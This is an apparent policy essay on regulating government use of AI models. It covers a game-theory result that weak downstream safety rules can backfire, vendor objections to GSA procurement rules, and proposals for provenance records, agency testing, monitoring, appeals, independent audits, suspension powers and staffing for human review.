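A rule that applies only to those who adapt a model may lead its original developer to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The work later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

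In the simplest version, the developer builds the model to a safety level $\beta_0$, and the specialist then raises it to $\beta_1$. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals $\beta_1$. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are

$$U_{\text{developer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2, \qquad U_{\text{specialist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2 .$$

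Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach at least 0.49, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist will supply the whole 0.49 as long as it still earns a small profit. The product then ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
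|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak downstream rule backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect is larger when the developer takes more of the revenue. A downstream rule cannot backfire if it demands at least as much safety as the firms would have reached without it. Rules on both firms can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

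Laufer cautions in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the game-theoretic model does not measure any existing law. It also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, whereas a real contractor can remove it through fine-tuning without noticing. One agency's testing rule is unlikely to change how a company trains an AI model that it sells worldwide. The effect is more plausible for a model made specially for government, because its developer might expect the customer to catch any faults. The study is a good reason to keep some duties on developers, but it does not justify less testing by agencies.

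### What suppliers say they can control

When the US General Services Administration (GSA) drafted its AI purchasing clause, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". Most of the coalition's members build on or use another company's model, so they cannot guarantee that the model is neutral or stop its developer's staff from reading prompts. The coalition asked GSA to excuse a contractor whenever a breach resulted from a developer's refusal to change its terms or disclose information.

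The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) went further. The group, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the clause to apply to model developers but not to companies that build software on their models. It also wanted GSA to drop the requirement that contractors pass duties up to developers, and to require them only to disclose which models they use. The benefits contractor would then be exempt, the developer would have no contract with the agency, and the agency would learn little more than the model's name.

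A small contractor cannot make OpenAI retrain a model, as the suppliers say, but it can test the assistant it built, choose a different model, and tell the agency what it could not find out. The developer can run worst-case tests and warn customers about new versions. Only the agency can decide whether officials may use the assistant to judge claims. The measures below therefore make each party responsible for what it controls, which would leave fewer gaps than making a single company responsible for everything.

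### A record of every modification and use

The name "R1 1776" was used for both an uncensored model and a compressed version that had become censored again. A useful record would therefore identify the exact weights file, any add-on or compression, the standing instructions, the document library, the connected tools and the approved uses. Software can record most of this automatically and store a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

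Recording how officials use a model takes more work, because they can start pasting in case files without any change to the software. The agency could read a random sample of 100 requests a month and note what each person was trying to do.

The Business Software Alliance objects that repeated fine-tuning and distillation can hide a model's origins. That may make a complete record of its origins impossible, but the agency can still fingerprint the file it runs and mark any missing history as "unknown". The alliance also worries that detailed logs could expose trade secrets. It suggests keeping enough log data for the government to investigate its own use of the system, which is a sensible standard.

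### Tests on the agency's own cases

New York and the VA could both have found serious faults by testing with questions or contracts that their staff already understood. The benefits agency would need to test with ordinary enquiries, harmful requests and questions on unrelated subjects. Marking 600 answers would take about ten hours. Writing good questions takes longer, but the agency can reuse most of them.

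The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software suppliers, objects to secret tests, arguing that companies cannot build to a standard they are not allowed to see. It prefers widely accepted public benchmarks, but those would barely cover an agency's own rules. The agency could publish the test's subjects, the pass mark and some sample questions, and keep the remaining questions secret.

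A more serious problem is that the agency's past decisions may be wrong, in which case the assistant could pass the test by repeating the agency's mistakes. Decisions that a tribunal has overturned would make good test cases, because someone outside the agency has already corrected them.

### Events that require a new test

New York changed its chatbot's model and contractor in 2024 and widened its purpose in 2025, without publishing a test result either time. A rule could have listed such changes in advance as ones that require testing. New weights should require a full test, whether they come from fine-tuning, compression or the developer's latest version. Adding a tool that can alter records should also require one, as should a new use that affects people's rights.

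Smaller changes happen too often for a full test each time. If clerks update the guidance twice a week, full tests would take about 80 hours a month, while short tests of 60 answers each would take about eight. A short test would probably catch an assistant that had begun promising people that their claims would succeed, but it would not catch a rare fault.

Testing rules can also discourage improvements. An official may keep an old model if replacing it with a better one means two weeks of paperwork. Urgent security repairs should go ahead at once and be tested within a few days. There are precedents for rules that apply to changes to a product instead of the original product. Williams and colleagues cite the certification of aircraft modifications, among other examples.

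### Notice in both directions

Anthropic helped solve the CDC's problem with refusals after hearing about it. Agencies need to report such problems to the developer, and the developer needs to warn agencies about new versions and known weaknesses. Brown argues that regulators should require channels for this information. Without a requirement, an agency depends on whatever channels its contract provides.

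Agencies can get some of this by choosing their suppliers. Williams and colleagues propose voluntary guidance under which downstream developers would modify only models whose developers accept incident reports and provide technical documents. The original developers would label versions clearly and, where possible, warn customers whose modifications seem to have increased the risk.

The coalition of contractors says commercial developers often do not share such information with customers. A large government has more bargaining power than a small contractor, but an open-weight developer may not know who its users are and can only post a public warning. Officials who receive 50 notices a month will stop reading them, so developers could send details only of changes likely to affect behaviour. Agencies could replace personal details with invented ones when describing a failure.

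### Monitoring and incident reports

Tests before launch cover only the questions someone thought to ask. After launch, a caseworker could mark a random sample of 400 real answers each month, which would take about seven hours. If 12 were wrong, the error rate would be 3%, give or take about 1.7 percentage points. With samples of this size, the agency could notice a jump from 3% to 12%, but not a rise to 4%. To detect the smaller rise reliably, it would need about 5,300 answers from before the change and another 5,300 from after it, which would take nearly 180 hours to mark in total.

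Small declines in accuracy will often go unnoticed unless people report wrong answers, as a business owner did in New York. A single address for reports and a named official would cost little. A database shared between agencies would help more, because a fault that one agency finds in a model may affect other agencies that use it.

Monitoring requires officials to read private conversations. They can remove names first and delete the transcripts after assessing them, but some claimants may still hesitate to ask about an undeclared savings account. Staff may also not report incidents if they expect blame, so an absence of reports does not necessarily mean that a system is working well.

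### A way for people to appeal

If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant not to apply, the claimant has no decision to appeal. The agency could fix this by accepting saved conversations as evidence and treating a late application as received on the day of the wrong answer. People who never used the system, such as the tenant of a misinformed landlord, also need a way to complain.

Appeals take a lot of staff time. A hundred a month at two hours each would take 200 hours, more than one official works in a month. Appeals take less time overall when the system makes fewer mistakes, which gives the agency a reason to improve it. The official who hears an appeal should form a view before seeing the model's recommendation, or the model's mistake may influence the second decision too.

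Appeals cannot replace testing, because many people will not know that the AI's answer was wrong, and those who do may lack the time or confidence to challenge it.

### Independent access, including to classified systems

Outsiders could investigate New York's chatbot by asking it questions, but they cannot query Claude Gov or Defense Llama. For those models, the public has only the accounts of companies and departments with an interest in the outcome. Even Anthropic cannot check how the military uses Claude Gov.

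An inspector general or a legislature's audit office could carry out this oversight with cleared technical staff. They would need to run their own tests on the system in its real configuration and read a sample of requests. They could then publish a short statement on whether the department had followed its own rules, without describing the operations involved. They should also be free to publish without the developer's approval, a freedom METR did not have when it reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss.

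The main objection is security. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and even a leaked failure rate could help an enemy. A small permanent team would be safer than a new group of consultants for each review. It would also avoid some of the delay from vetting, which took 18 months for Anthropic's facility clearance. Some findings would have to be kept from the public, but legislators with the right clearance could still see them.

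Auditors should check whether the model is reliable enough for the work and whether officials are using it as approved, but they should not decide which military operations are acceptable.

### The power to suspend a system

New York's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters published its errors. Agencies are more likely to act if they choose the conditions for suspension before launch, when nobody's reputation depends on the system. The benefits agency might decide to stop the assistant from answering eligibility questions if more than 5% of its sampled answers to them were wrong.

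Even this partial suspension would send staff about 24,000 questions a month, which would take 2,000 hours to answer at five minutes each. The agency could keep the assistant running for addresses and forms, put a clear notice on the page, and give priority to people facing a deadline. On a military network, returning to an earlier version the department had already tested would usually be safer than having no model.

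An agency needs a fallback even if it never suspends a model itself, because the developer may withdraw one. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone.

### Practice in Canada and Britain

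Canada already requires some of these measures. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make or support decisions about people, if the government built or bought them after April 1, 2020. Before using a system, a department must publish an assessment of its likely effects, and it must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. For systems above the lowest of four impact levels, at least one qualified expert must review the plans. The expert may come from a university, a contractor or another part of government. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the review or a summary before using the system.

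This peer review happens at the right time, but it can consist only of reading documents, and a reviewer who never ran the MyCity chatbot might have approved it. Compliance has also been hard to check. The Canadian Press reported in April 2024 that Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had compiled a register of 303 automated tools in the federal government. The official collection held only 18 assessments. Many of the tools may not have needed one, but outsiders could not easily tell which.

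Britain has a public register based on its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since February 2024, central departments have had to use it for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting them. The form has fields for the model's version and performance, details that would have made New York's annual list much more useful. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on the register in January 2025.

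Both governments have published more since those counts, but the early figures suggest that a duty to publish needs someone to check for missing entries and a deadline that departments cannot quietly ignore.

### Too few people to check

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person checks an AI system's work, was "untenable" in government. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work without a person checking them only if they had few privileges and a narrow role, and ran on well-protected networks with continuous monitoring.

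Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people involved, saying that if you give a gun to a child, "you are still responsible for the consequences."

Rojas is right that checking every answer from the benefits assistant would take too much staff time. Reading 40,000 answers a month at a minute each would take 667 hours, or nearly five full-time staff. The measures above would take about 50 hours a month, or a third of one person's time. That covers marking 400 sampled answers, running one full test and eight short ones, and spending 25 hours on records and reports. It doesn't include appeals or the initial work of writing the tests.

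Decisions about claims need more reviewers. If the system makes 3,000 recommendations a month and a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing all of them would take 1,500 hours, or about 11 staff. If 600 of those recommendations are to reject a claim, two people could examine every rejection while a colleague checked a sample of the approvals. Nobody would then lose a benefit solely because the model had misread a file, but some wrong approvals would get through, and the agency might later ask people to repay money they had spent.

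Following Rojas's advice on privileges would also leave staff less to check, because an assistant that can look up an address but not change it cannot corrupt a record. Another model could mark some of the answers, provided people regularly check its marking.

Agencies can also limit how many systems they run. Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said her team often receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can support. A benefits agency that cannot spare two people to review rejections should use the assistant only for forms and addresses, and leave decisions about claims to its officials.
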